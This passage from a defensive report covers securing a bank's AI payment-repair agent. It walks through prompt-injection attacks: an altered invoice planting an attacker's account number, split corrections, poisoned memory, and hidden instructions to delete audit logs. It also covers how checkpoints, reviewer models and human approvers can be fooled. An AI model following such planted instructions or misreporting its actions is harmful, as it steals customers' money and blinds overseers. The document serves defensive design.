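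Kodathala goes further and requires a cryptographic signature on every message from a human user. The gateway links each of the agent's requests to the last person whose signature it verified, so a stranger can't gain the owner's permissions by claiming to be the owner. In a comparison based on nine types of incident, this design blocked all nine, while a version that checked requests but not users blocked four. Kodathala rebuilt the simpler version from another system's published design, so the comparison shows what the signatures add but not which of the two products is better.

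Signatures would do little to protect the repair agent, because its work arrives from payment networks and no user requests each repair. The agent uses the false account number in Brandt's invoice under its own authority.

### The theft through C&M Software

Restricting what an agent can write doesn't stop a thief who has another login to the same systems. In June 2025, criminals stole money from several Brazilian institutions through C&M Software, a company that connects them to the central bank. LACNIC's *Multi Million Dollar Attack on the Brazilian Financial System* (2025) reports that police investigations found the criminals had bribed a C&M employee for access credentials. They used these to reach the accounts of several of C&M's corporate clients.

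The money came from reserve accounts, which institutions hold at the central bank to settle payments with each other. BMP, one of the institutions, discovered unauthorised transfers through Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, and contacted C&M at 5 a.m. on 30 June. LACNIC cites a press report that BMP lost $72 million and recovered $29 million, or about 40%.

Bitdefender reports that police arrested an IT worker at C&M on suspicion of selling his login, and puts the total theft at about $140 million from six institutions. Insurance Journal (2025), which carried an early Reuters report, also counts six victims, BMP and five others. The Paypers' later article, *BTG Pactual suspends Pix after USD 18 million attack*, gives $152 million and at least eight institutions. Both totals appear to be conversions of 800 million reais, so the exchange rate probably explains the difference in dollars,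 but the number of victims is less certain.

Police described a bought login, and C&M Software's commercial director told Reuters that the attack involved fraudulent use of client credentials. The Paypers also attributes the theft to "vulnerabilities" in C&M Software, which could suggest a software flaw instead. C&M said its critical systems were intact, which is plausible if the intruders logged in like any other user.

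Short-lived credentials would have made a copied password less useful, but they wouldn't necessarily have stopped this theft, because an employee with legitimate access can get a new token every morning and sell that too. A thief with a clerk's login won't go through the agent's gateway, so a bank has to apply its rules on recipients and amounts to every login that can move money.

### Proposing entries instead of posting them

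A manipulated agent can do much less damage if it can only propose entries. In this arrangement the repair agent has no login to the ledger. It sends proposals to a posting service, a conventional program that checks them against fixed rules and makes the entries itself. For Weber's €500, the steps would be:

1. The agent sends the number of the waiting item and the account it thinks should receive the money. It cannot specify an amount or an account to debit.
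2. The posting service retrieves the original message from the payment network and takes the amount, the recipient's name and the mistyped account number from there.
3. It checks that the item is still waiting and not on hold, that the proposed account belongs to someone called Weber, and that its number differs from the mistyped one by no more than a digit or two.
4. It debits the suspense account and credits Weber with the full €500, in one transaction, and marks the item as closed so that nobody can use it again.
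5. If any check fails, it posts nothing and sends the item to staff.

An attacker who manipulates the agent can now influence only the choice of account, and the service compares that choice with a message the agent can't edit. The thirty corrections of €9,500 fail because each item gets one credit for its full amount. The €9,000 entry for the accomplice fails because no waiting payment matches it.

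Some legitimate repairs will also fail a check, because a customer may have changed her name after marrying, for example, or a company may use a trading name. If 5% of the 4,000 daily items failed, staff would have to repair 200 by hand. At three minutes each, that would take 10 hours a day, compared with 200 hours to check every item.

Banks call this separation of duties between proposing and posting "maker-checker", and AWS recommends it for agents. But AWS allows the supervisor of a critical action to be another agent, and FINOS suggests having several types of agent help approve high-risk operations. A second agent that reads the same altered invoice isn't an independent checker. The posting service is harder to manipulate because it never interprets the invoice.

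These restrictions may be hard to apply to an older core system, which may offer other programs only a broad service account, a software login with permission to post almost anything to any account. FINOS concedes that integrating such controls with legacy systems can be challenging, but doesn't say how many banks face this problem.

A posting service can limit what an agent writes even when an old ledger offers only a broad login. Only the service gets the broad login, and the agent gets a narrow one to the service. The ledger doesn't have to change, but it will record every entry under the service's login, so the service has to keep its own record of which agent proposed what. The service also becomes the most valuable target in the arrangement, since anyone who takes it over can post freely. The bank should keep it small, restrict who can change its code, and configure the network so that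 the broad login works only from the service's own machines.

### Enforcing the rules outside the model

FINOS states that "a policy held only in the agent's prompt is guidance, not enforcement." Under its framework, a check counts as enforcement only if the agent can't alter, restart or bypass it. Bankr's block on messages from Grok, which was lost when the agent was rewritten, would have failed this test.

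Kodathala's test of 15 models shows why it helps to keep the rules outside the model. The models faced eight attack scenarios, with five runs of each. Among the models that completed all eight, the share of scenarios in which a model never attempted the dangerous action ranged from 38% to 100%. With the gateway in place, no dangerous request from any model got through. As Kodathala acknowledges, this result follows from the rules, because the gateway denied the tools that the attacks needed. The bank can therefore replace the model without relying on the new one to refuse the same requests.

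The rules must check the values in a request as well as its form. FINOS gives the example of two delete commands that look alike, but one removes a single folder and the other removes the whole disk. Similarly, a €9,000 correction for the right customer has the same form as one for an accomplice.

Designers must also decide how much to tell the agent when the service rejects a request. Kodathala's gateway returns a specific reason, such as the caller's role or the forbidden file path, which helps an agent that hasn't been manipulated correct a mistake. FINOS recommends brief refusals and a limit on the number per session, because an attacker can use repeated refusals to work out the rules. FINOS's advice seems better for payment repair, because staff can read the detailed reason in the log and the agent only needs to be told that the item has gone to them.

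### The payment-repair agent before and after

Applied to the repair agent, the procedure produces these changes:

| Permission | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Payee account numbers and names | Changes the permanent record | Proposes a number for one payment, which the customer or the receiving bank must confirm |
| Customers' phone numbers and addresses | Can change them | None |
| Corrections from the suspense account | Posts any amount up to €10,000 to any account | Proposes one recipient for one waiting item |
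| Held payments | Can release them | Can attach evidence for a compliance officer |
| Limits and interest rates | Can change them | None |
| Procedures and memory | Reads a shared folder and keeps notes between items | Reads approved versions and keeps no notes |
| Database commands | Can change or delete tables | None |
| Credentials | Permanent password | Own identity, with a five-minute token for each item |

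The restrictions close some of the scenarios completely, as far as this agent is concerned, and others only in part.

| Restriction | What it closes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| No changes to permanent payee records | A payee altered for a payment months later; a name altered to avoid a sanctions match | Brandt's single payment, if whoever confirms the number relies on the invoice |
| No changes to contact details | A confirmation call diverted to the attacker | Changes by staff or other programs |
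| One proposed recipient for each waiting item | The €285,000 split into thirty; the €9,000 entry with no payment behind it | A payment credited to another customer with the same name and a similar number |
| No release of held payments | Release by the agent alone | A compliance officer who believes the forged document |
| No changes to limits or rates | A raised limit or altered interest rule | An insider who edits the price list another agent uses |
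| Approved procedures and no notes | Poisoned memory | A false rule that someone approves |
| No database commands | Mass deletion, overwriting and structural changes | A maintenance agent with its own login |

An attack using a false instruction from the correspondence agent remains possible throughout, because it uses the payment agent's permissions. The bank has to repeat the procedure for every agent that can write and every agent that sends requests to one that can.

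An insider could also create a fake waiting item for the repair agent to place. The posting service will catch this only if it gets its items directly from the payment network's messages, not from a list that staff can edit.

### Permitted calls that combine into a forbidden result

Checking each request separately doesn't rule out a harmful sequence. Suppose the repair agent still has its old permissions and changes Keller's account number to the attacker's. The payment software sends the €8,400, and the agent changes the number back. The bank permits both changes, and the payment software works normally. Anyone who looks up Keller the next day will see the correct number, though the change log will list both changes.

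*Agent Action Authorization Bypass*, a risk entry in version 3 of the FINOS framework (26 October 2026), describes four ways an agent might exceed its authority. The agent could find an interface nobody meant it to use, combine permitted calls into a result it isn't allowed to produce, skip an approval step, or gradually interpret its permissions more broadly. In FINOS's example of a combination, which involves only reading, a risk-assessment agent gathers information from several permitted sources and uses it to make a decision that belongs to someone else.

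The last of the four is a danger mainly when the permissions are written as text for the model to interpret. If a posting service enforces the permissions, it will reject a request that exceeds them, however broadly the agent interprets them.

The matching mitigation is the least-privilege framework. To guard against combinations, it recommends that no single agent be able to complete a high-risk process from start to finish, and that the access controls themselves enforce business rules. A related control in the October version adds rules about which tools an agent may not use together, approved sequences for common tasks, and steps that a human must approve. In Keller's case, a suitable rule would hold every payment to a payee whose number has just changed until the customer confirms it.

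Listing every forbidden combination of calls in advance is hard. An agent with ten tools has 100 possible sequences of two calls and 1,000 of three, and whether a sequence is harmful may also depend on the values in the calls. For a repetitive task like payment repair, it is easier to list the permitted sequences and reject the rest. The service still needs a record of what happened to each item or payee, perhaps weeks earlier and through a different agent.

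FINOS doesn't report tests of how well these controls work, so its framework is better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of what stops an attack. Kodathala says aiAuthZ doesn't prevent harmful sequences of permitted calls.

### What the aiAuthZ test shows about payee lists

A payee list allows payments only to accounts that someone has already approved. Kodathala tested one in July 2026 on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, using Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The test ran each model on 20 pairs of a user task and an attack under three conditions: no defence, "spotlighting" (which marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions), and the aiAuthZ gateway.

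| Model and defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, none | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fable 5, spotlighting | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Fable 5, aiAuthZ | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, none | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, spotlighting | 10% | 100% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, aiAuthZ | 0% | 80% | 40% |

No attack succeeded even without a defence, so the test can't show that the gateway lowered the success rate. With 20 failures in 20 attempts, the upper bound on each model's success rate is 13.9% with or without the gateway. The two successes under spotlighting are also weak evidence that spotlighting had an effect. If it made no difference, two successes among Gemini's 40 attempts would both fall in the spotlighting group about 24% of the time.

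The gateway blocked seven requests that would have helped the attacker, including payments, changes that redirected scheduled payments, and two password changes. Kodathala credits the payee list, but a list of payees can't stop a password change, so another rule must have blocked those two. The blocks also don't show that the gateway prevented seven thefts, because the models had completed no attacks when run without it.

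The test does show that the rule worked as written on these seven requests. This is useful for checking an installation, and a small sample is enough because a fixed rule gives the same result every time. Measuring how much the list reduces losses would require testing it with models that can sometimes be manipulated and attackers who adapt to the list. Kodathala developed aiAuthZ and is the paper's only author, but reports the unfavourable figures and notes that any gateway with the same list would have blocked the same payments.

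The list also reduced the share of tasks each model completed when there was no attack from 100% to 80%, because the gateway blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee. Since one payment changed the score by 20 percentage points, the test must have included only about five tasks, so 20% isn't a good estimate of how much legitimate work a bank would lose. A bank could make its own estimate by counting how many payments in its records went to first-time recipients.

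Fable 5 also completed none of the users' tasks when an attack was present, with or without a defence. A repair agent that behaved this way would be safe from theft, but an attacker could stop a customer's repairs by planting text in the customer's invoices.

A payee list offers no protection if the agent can edit it. The repair agent's original job included amending payee details, so it could have added the attacker's account and then paid it. The list has to be stored where the agent can't change it, and someone else must approve additions, preferably the customer through the banking app.

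The list must also contain account numbers, because in Brandt's case the name "Keller" was already familiar. Each customer needs a separate list. If the bank treats an account as safe because any of its customers has paid it before, an attacker can get his account approved by becoming a customer and sending it €1.

These controls don't protect corrections within the bank, where the accomplice is a genuine customer with a valid account. For those corrections, the bank has to rely on the posting service's comparison of each one with the original payment message, rather than on the list.

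### Keeping untrusted text from choosing the action

Some designs try to prevent outside text from determining what the agent does next. CaMeL, one of the two defences that stopped every banking attack in the AutoDojo tests, turns the user's trusted request into a fixed program before the agent uses any outside data. An invoice can supply a value for a step in that program but can't add a step. CaMeL also checks where each value came from.

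Suppose an employee asks an agent to pay an invoice. The program might have three steps: read the amount and account number, check that the account belongs to an approved payee, and send the payment. An instruction in the invoice to change a password has no effect because the program has no such step. A false account number is harder to stop because the program is supposed to read an account number from the invoice. The payment fails only if the rule about sources prohibits using an account number from an invoice.

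The same rule also blocks legitimate invoices. In the AutoDojo tests, DeepSeek-v4-Flash with CaMeL failed more than half of the ordinary banking tasks it could complete without it. Some of those tasks require the agent to learn what to do from a document, which a design that fixes the steps beforehand can't easily allow. The share of tasks lost depends heavily on the kind of work, so it may differ for a bank's own agent. Kodathala didn't test aiAuthZ against CaMeL, and it remains unclear which would stop more attacks for the same loss of completed tasks.

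Payment repair suits a fixed sequence better than most office work does, because nearly every item needs the same steps. The bank's programmers can code those steps, as in the posting service, and use the model only to suggest the recipient. Staff would handle unusual items, such as a payment that the sender wants divided between two accounts.

The source of the account number remains a problem for outgoing payments like Brandt's. If the bank accepts numbers from invoices, the attacker's number gets through, and if it refuses them, the agent can't finish the repair alone. The most practical compromise is probably for the bank to let the agent find the number, then hold the payment until Brandt or the receiving bank confirms the number. This gives up some of the speed that made the agent attractive, but only for payments to a new account.

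## Setting limits and human approval thresholds

Some attacks on the repair agent can still succeed after the bank has restricted it. The bank can reduce the damage by limiting how much money the agent can move and by having a person approve certain actions first. But low limits delay genuine payments and approvals take staff time, so the bank should start by calculating how much it could lose before anyone stops the agent.

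### Exposure before detection

The calculation multiplies three numbers:

exposure = amount per item × harmful items per hour × hours until someone stops the agent

Suppose an attack begins at 5 p.m., as the staff go home, and gets 30 harmful items an hour through, each at the €10,000 limit. If nobody notices until 9 a.m., the agent will have moved €4.8 million in 16 hours. If someone stops it after half an hour, the exposure is €150,000.

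| Amount per item | Harmful items per hour | Hours until stopped | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10,000 | 30 | 16 | €4,800,000 |
| €10,000 | 30 | 0.5 | €150,000 |
| €1,000 | 30 | 16 | €480,000 |
| €1,000 | 167 | 16 | about €2,700,000 |

The bank sets the limit, but the attacker has some influence over how many items are corrupted. An agent that handles 4,000 items a day processes about 167 an hour, and a false rule in its procedures could affect all of them. In the last row, the bank cuts the limit to a tenth and the attacker responds by corrupting every item, so the exposure falls by less than half.

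The third number is the time until the agent stops. If monitoring raises an alarm after 20 minutes but nobody responds for another hour, the exposure in the first example is €400,000.

Exposure leaves out both the chance of an attack and any money the bank recovers, so it isn't a forecast of losses. The bank should calculate exposure separately for internal corrections, which it can often reverse, and for instant payments, which it usually can't.

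### Cumulative limits

A cumulative limit caps the total an agent may move within a period, however the agent divides it. The exposure is then the lower of the formula's result and the amount the cap allows.

Suppose the bank lets the agent send no more than €50,000 a day to new payees and refers anything above that to staff. The attack above moves €300,000 an hour, so if all the harmful payments go to new payees, it reaches the cap in ten minutes. After that, it makes little difference whether someone stops the agent within half an hour or the next morning.

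But an attack from 5 p.m. to 9 a.m. spans two calendar days. If the count restarts at midnight, the agent can send €50,000 before midnight and another €50,000 after. An attacker who knows this could take the full €100,000 within 20 minutes. The bank can prevent this by counting payments over the previous 24 hours instead of since midnight.

| Time until stopped | No cumulative limit | €50,000 per calendar day | €50,000 in any 24 hours |
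|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | €150,000 | €50,000, or €100,000 around midnight | €50,000 |
| 16 hours overnight | €4,800,000 | €100,000 | €50,000 |
| 30 days | €216,000,000 | €1,550,000 | €1,500,000 |

The last row matters because Keller might not complain about a missing payment for a month. A daily limit slows a patient attacker without stopping him, so the bank also needs a limit over a longer period, such as €200,000 in any 30 days.

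Cumulative limits also reduce the loss from split payments. An attacker who wants €90,000 can take it in ten payments of €9,000, each below the €10,000 threshold for human approval. Under the €50,000 cumulative limit, the first five go through, so the attacker still gets €45,000, half of what he wanted. The payment software holds the sixth because it would raise the total to €54,000.

How well the limit works depends on what it counts:

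- If a payee stops being "new" after one payment, the attacker can send himself €1 first. The bank could treat a payee as new for 30 days instead.
- A limit on new payees doesn't cover a correction credited to an existing customer, such as the accomplice with the €9,000 entry. Corrections need their own total, both for each recipient and for the agent as a whole.
- A limit for each paying customer isn't enough by itself. If an attacker reached the payments of 100 customers, a €50,000 limit for each would allow €5 million.
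- If two copies of the agent check the total at the same moment, both might find €40,000 and send €9,000, for a total of €58,000. The payment software has to reserve each amount in the same step in which it checks the total.

A cumulative limit also delays legitimate payments. If genuine repairs to new payees average €2,000, the agent reaches €50,000 after 25 of them, and the 26th customer has to wait for a member of staff. The bank can look up how much its customers sent to new payees on past busy days and set the limit a little above that.

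### How much staff can review

Staff would need 200 hours a day to check all 4,000 items at three minutes each. If the bank refers only some of the items to them, the hours fall in proportion.

| Share referred | Items a day | Staff hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 10 |
| 20% | 800 | 40 |
| 40% | 1,600 | 80 |
| 100% | 4,000 | 200 |

If an employee can review payments for seven hours a day, 5% is work for two people and 40% is work for twelve.

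Suppose 5% of the items are above €10,000 and 40% are above €1,000. Lowering the approval threshold from €10,000 to €1,000 would then take another 70 staff hours a day and still leave at least €480,000 exposed in the overnight attack. The €50,000 cumulative limit leaves much less exposed, and staff review only the payments that take the total above it. But the limit doesn't check whether any payment is correct, so a bank that relied on it alone would be accepting a loss of up to €50,000 in each attack.

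A reviewer can compare a name with a payment message in three minutes, but phoning Keller might take fifteen. At fifteen minutes each, even 200 items would take 50 hours.

An attacker can also overload the reviewers. If he sends 1,000 payments of two cents each, the amount used in the Bunq test, with details that need a human decision, he spends €20 and creates 50 hours of work. Staff with a long queue will be tempted to approve items quickly. The bank should therefore limit how many items one sender can put in the queue, and an item that nobody has reviewed in time should expire without going through.

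### Actions that need approval at any amount

An approval threshold in euros never applies to a change with no amount. When the agent changes Keller's account number, no money moves, so the change wouldn't trigger even a €1 threshold. The bank could value the change by the payments likely to follow, which would be €100,800 a year if Brandt pays Keller €8,400 a month. It is simpler to require confirmation for every change to a payee's account number, and this also covers small suppliers who may receive large payments later.

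Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, or IMDA, published a general framework for AI agents in January 2026. It bases an agent's risk on what the agent can do, how reversible its actions are and how much autonomy it has. A summary by LatticeFlow AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, lists the framework's checkpoints for human approval:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data
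- irreversible actions, such as deletions and payments
- behaviour that is unusual for the agent
- anything above a threshold the user has set

The summary recommends matching approval to the level of risk instead of reviewing everything, although the second item, read literally, would require human approval for every payment. The bank still has to decide which payments are risky enough to need it. The summary also recommends denying an action when no supervisor can be reached or no approval policy covers it.

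Applied to payments and account data, these ideas could produce the following rules. The amounts are only illustrations.

| Action | Why the risk differs | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correction to a matching account at the bank | Reversible until the customer moves the money | Automatic up to €10,000, within the cumulative limits |
| Payment to an account the customer has paid before | Hard to reverse, but familiar | Automatic up to €10,000, unless the payee's details have just changed |
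| Payment to a new account number | Hard to reverse and new | Confirmation at any amount |
| Change to a payee record or phone number | No amount, but affects later payments | Confirmation every time |
| Change to an interest rate or limit | No amount, but affects many transactions | Approval by someone who can see the original decision |
| Release of a payment on hold | May break the law even if the amount is small | Compliance officer |

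The bank could delay outgoing instant payments of money credited by a correction for a few hours, so that the correction can still be reversed. Most customers wouldn't notice the delay, but someone who had already waited a week for the money probably would.

### One payment through the SAFR checkpoint

On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a white paper on checking agents' actions before they take effect. "Runtime" means while the agent is working. PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists eight companies that helped develop SAFR: Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorgan Chase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa.

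SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent and the systems it acts on, which is where the repair agent's posting service already sits. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes SAFR's four components. They share a record called the governance envelope, which contains what the agent intends to do, its reasons and its evidence.

Suppose Brandt's payment of €8,400 reaches such a checkpoint with the account number from the altered invoice.

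1. The agent submits an envelope. It proposes to send €8,400 to this account, gives the failed payment as the reason, and attaches the invoice as evidence.
2. The *agent identity* component compares the agent with its entry in the bank's register. The payment would go no further if the agent weren't registered.
3. The *controls repository*, which is the bank's rulebook, supplies the rules for this kind of payment. Here these are the €10,000 threshold, the €50,000 cumulative limit, the sanctions check and the rule about new account numbers.
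4. The *disposition engine* applies the rules. The amount is below the threshold, the sanctions check finds no match, and new payees have received only €20,000 in the past 24 hours. But Brandt has never paid this account before, so the engine refers the payment to a person. An employee rings Keller on the number already on file, learns that the account isn't Keller's and refuses the payment.
5. The *audit log* keeps the envelope, the rules applied, the outcome and the time each stage took, in a form that shows any later tampering.

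The disposition engine can produce four outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | The action doesn't go ahead | The agent tries to send a payment that is on hold for sanctions |
| Escalate | The action waits for a person | Brandt's payment |
| Auto-execute | The action goes ahead | Weber's €500, credited to the matching account |
| Observe | The action goes ahead, with a flag for monitoring | A correction of €9,000 to an account that rarely receives money |

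"Observe" suits a correction that the bank can reverse. With an instant payment, staff would get the flag after the money had gone.

*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists the five factors SAFR uses to choose an outcome: reversibility, financial materiality, customer impact, regulatory sensitivity, and novelty or anomaly. The bank sets the thresholds in its own rulebook. If the bank in the example had written rules only about amounts, the engine would have sent €8,400 to the attacker and recorded the decision without error.

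The envelope is another weak point, since the agent writes it. Boksic reports that the white paper acknowledges that a sophisticated injection could produce a false but consistent account of what the agent did. His employer, Treblle, sells software that records requests between programs, and he recommends comparing the envelope with such a record. The comparison would reveal an agent that falsely claimed to have checked the recipient's name. In Brandt's case, however, the agent did read that number in the invoice, so the envelope and the independent record would match.

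Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to install the checkpoint. The agent can produce an envelope before each action, or a gateway can intercept the requests that an existing agent sends. It is harder to misrepresent what the agent is requesting with a gateway, because the gateway receives the actual request.

A bank can't cite SAFR as a rule it has to follow. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that the framework sets no regulatory or supervisory expectations and doesn't predict future ones. On 5 August, MAS confirmed to parliament that its separate guidelines on AI risk, which it was still finalising, cover agents. Although SAFR is voluntary, Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* reasonably advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it, because earlier voluntary frameworks in Singapore came to shape MAS's supervision.

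Companies have applied SAFR to payments, wealth management and work with clients. *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS has also released open-source software that implements it, so other banks can experiment with the checkpoint. SAFR's design is sensible, but there is no published evidence yet of how well it works. The accounts of the pilots describe the tasks but don't give the share of harmful actions the checkpoint stopped or the number of good ones it delayed.

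### Two mistakes that people approved at Citi

Brandt's payment was safe because an employee rang Keller. Two errors at the US bank Citi show how approval can fail when reviewers check nothing beyond their own screens. Neither error involved an AI agent or an attacker.

In August 2020 Citibank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to pay the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It sent them almost $900 million, most of it the bank's own money. According to the Manhattan federal court's 2021 judgment, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, the software required staff to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and then direct the principal to an internal account. Doing so required changing three settings, and staff changed only one.

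Three people had to agree to the payment: one who entered it, one who checked it and a senior manager who approved it. All three believed the one setting was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank, but some money was supposed to leave, and the warning didn't include the amount.

Citibank noticed the next day. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and a court ruled in 2021 that they could keep it. An appeals court overturned that decision in September 2022, more than two years after the payment.

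*Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'* (Financial Times, 2025) describes the second error, which happened in April 2024. Citi meant to credit a customer with $280 but credited $81 trillion, because an employee using a backup screen didn't delete the 15 zeros already in the amount field. A second employee, who was supposed to check the transaction, missed the error. A third noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the posting, and Citi reversed the entry several hours later. No money left the bank, and Citi said its other controls would have prevented that.

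Simple numerical limits would have stopped both errors. The Revlon payment was more than 100 times the interest due, and the $81 trillion credit was more than 30 times Citi's total assets. A program could have caught them without interpreting the transactions, by comparing the outgoing total with the amount due and rejecting any credit larger than the bank's total assets. An attacker would choose a more plausible amount, so such limits can't replace reviewers. But the cases show that adding a second or third reviewer helps little if they all share the same misunderstanding.

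### Reviewers who trust the machine

Reviewing an agent's work may be harder than reviewing a colleague's because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept automated advice even when they have the information to reject it.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans. Each scan came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system, and some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among the most experienced radiologists, from 82% to 46%.

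A second reviewer may not solve this. Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, compared pairs with people working alone in a simulated flight task. The pairs were just as likely to follow wrong automated directions and to miss problems the system hadn't pointed out. Training on automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong directions, but they still missed the problems.

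People also overlook things they rarely find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If a bank refers 200 payments a day to reviewers and 4 are attacks, 2% of the payments they examine are harmful, which is close to the lower rate in the study.

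None of these people were checking payments, so a bank shouldn't use the percentages in its own risk estimates. But if reviewers missed 30% of harmful payments, an attacker who got five of them to review would have an 83% chance that at least one went through (1 − 0.7^5).

The bank can measure how often its own approvers miss false payments by planting some in the queue, with software that blocks them even if they are approved. If the approvers catch all 20 planted payments, the true miss rate could still be as high as 13.9%, at 95% confidence.

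It probably also helps to give reviewers a task they can't complete by agreeing with the agent. For a new payee, the employee could type in the account number Keller gives over the phone, without seeing the agent's number, and the software could then compare the two. The approval screen should also show the total that will leave the bank, which the warning in the Revlon case didn't.

### Does a human need to approve every payment?

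Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England says it is unrealistic for humans to review every agent action. Bank of America's chief executive wants a human to authorise money leaving an account.

One reason to accept Breeden's view is that the repair agent would save staff little work if they had to review every item. The SAFR white paper takes the same position, saying that volume and speed "make traditional per-action oversight operationally impossible" (quoted in Akka's *Agentic AI for regulated finance*). Akka has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells a platform with such automatic checks, but the workload argument doesn't depend on Akka. Research on rare errors also supports Breeden's view, since people who approve thousands of good payments are likely to miss the bad one.

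A payment is often the last step the bank can control. A human approver can call the supplier, notice that a story makes no sense, and be held responsible for the decision. If nobody has to approve payments below €10,000, an attacker can avoid human attention by keeping each payment below that amount.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. An agent might read ten records and compare three names before it proposes one payment, so a human could authorise every payment without reviewing every action. Bank of America's concern is with consumers' deposits, and those customers could confirm payments themselves in the banking app. A bank with 4,000 such payments a day would then need no extra reviewers, and Brandt is more likely than a clerk to know whether Keller has changed banks. But customers can be careless too, and a convincing fraudster may persuade them to confirm.

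It also matters whether a human has to authorise each payment or can authorise a group of them beforehand. A customer with a standing order approves the rent once, and the bank pays it every month. A customer could similarly let an agent pay five named suppliers up to €10,000 a month in total. MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, seems to favour this approach. In a speech on 19 November, reported in The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, he said that an agent's instructions should specify what it may do and within what limits, and that agents with more discretion need stronger controls.

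Disagreement remains over modest but unfamiliar payments, such as €800 to a new supplier. Bank of America's rule would require human approval each time, while a bank that followed Breeden might let the agent make such payments up to a cumulative limit. The better choice depends on how many of these payments there are and how much money the bank can recover. For the repair agent, the stricter rule seems right for new account numbers, because the attacker in Brandt's case needs to change them. Corrections that match the original payment message can go through without human approval.

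### A second model as the reviewer

A language model could review all 4,000 items in the time a clerk takes to check a few. A bank might therefore have a second model approve the agent's proposals and refer only the doubtful ones to staff.

This helps less if the two models fail on the same attacks. Suppose an attack fools the agent 10% of the time.

| How often the attack also fools the reviewer when it has fooled the agent | Attacks that pass both |
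|---|---|
| 10%, as if the two failed independently | 1% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 100% | 10% |

Two copies of the same model with the same invoice would probably be near the bottom of the table. Using another company's model should help, but perhaps less than a bank would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. These were ordinary mistakes on test questions, so the result doesn't show how often one attack would fool two models. An attacker could also look for text that fools both, which would increase the overlap.

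The bank can make the reviewer more independent by giving it the original payment message and Keller's payment history. The reviewer shouldn't see the invoice or the agent's reasons, because either could contain the attacker's text. With only the message and the history, though, it will mostly detect that the account number is new, which a fixed rule can establish with certainty. A conventional program is also better suited to checking amounts and cumulative totals, because it calculates them correctly every time and can't be persuaded to make an exception.

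A reviewing model is more useful for odd patterns that no rule covers, such as a bakery that suddenly pays three shipping companies. The bank can test the model on past payments and on attacks that have already fooled the agent.

The reviewer's permissions matter more than its accuracy. If it can approve payments that would otherwise need a person's approval, an attacker who fools it has removed a safeguard. A reviewer that can only refer payments to staff leaves the other rules in place when it misses something, and its false alarms only add work for staff. Wrongly flagging 5% of the 4,000 items, for example, adds 10 staff hours a day.

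## Detecting, stopping and reversing false entries

An attacker can keep a false entry within every limit in the bank's rulebook, and a tired reviewer can approve one that breaks a limit. The bank therefore also has to find false entries after the agent has made them, stop the agent before it makes more, and correct the ledger. The exposure calculated in the previous section grows the longer this takes.

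### Matching the ledger with outside records

Reconciliation works only against records the agent can't change, such as the payment network's messages. The bank also has to match each credit from the suspense account to one incoming payment message with the same amount and recipient. The €9,000 that the agent credited to an accomplice has no such message, because the payment never arrived. Comparing the balance of the bank's account at the central bank with the central bank's statement would miss this false credit, because the credit didn't change that account.

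Nightly matching gives an attacker up to a day before the next check. A program could match items continuously, but it would also find harmless differences, because a message and its posting rarely arrive at the same moment. The bank could raise an alert only when a difference lasts more than an hour.

### Old suspense items and changed records

An ageing check lists the items in a suspense account by how long they have waited. If most repairs take a day, somebody should explain any item still there after a week. The check misses money that a manipulated agent quickly sends to the wrong account, because the item leaves the suspense account before it looks overdue. An insider could also make an old item look new by closing it and opening another for the same amount. To prevent this, the software should count the age from the date of the original payment message.

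The same program can compare the total of the waiting items with the account balance every night, which would have exposed the accomplice's €9,000 credit within a day.

Changes to payees and rules often create no ledger entry, so they need their own alerts. The bank should send each alert as soon as the change is made, because a daily comparison of records would miss an account number that the agent changed and then restored between comparisons. Payee alerts should go to the customer, using contact details that were on file before any recent change. Changes to interest rates and limits are rare enough for an employee to compare each one with the decision that authorised it.

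### Logs that reveal tampering

All these checks depend on records of what the agent did, and an attacker may try to change those too. *Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance* (2026), by security specialists from the banks and insurers in the European Financial Services Round Table (EFR), describes an invoice with hidden instructions to delete the audit log. It proposes removing hidden text from documents and rejecting any agent plan that includes deleting logs. It also recommends that agents have no ability to modify logs, which is the stronger protection because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

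An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. To make tampering visible, the software can link the entries with a hash, a short code calculated from a piece of text. Changing one character of the text produces a different hash, and finding another text with the same hash is practically impossible. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. In this example, the hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones:

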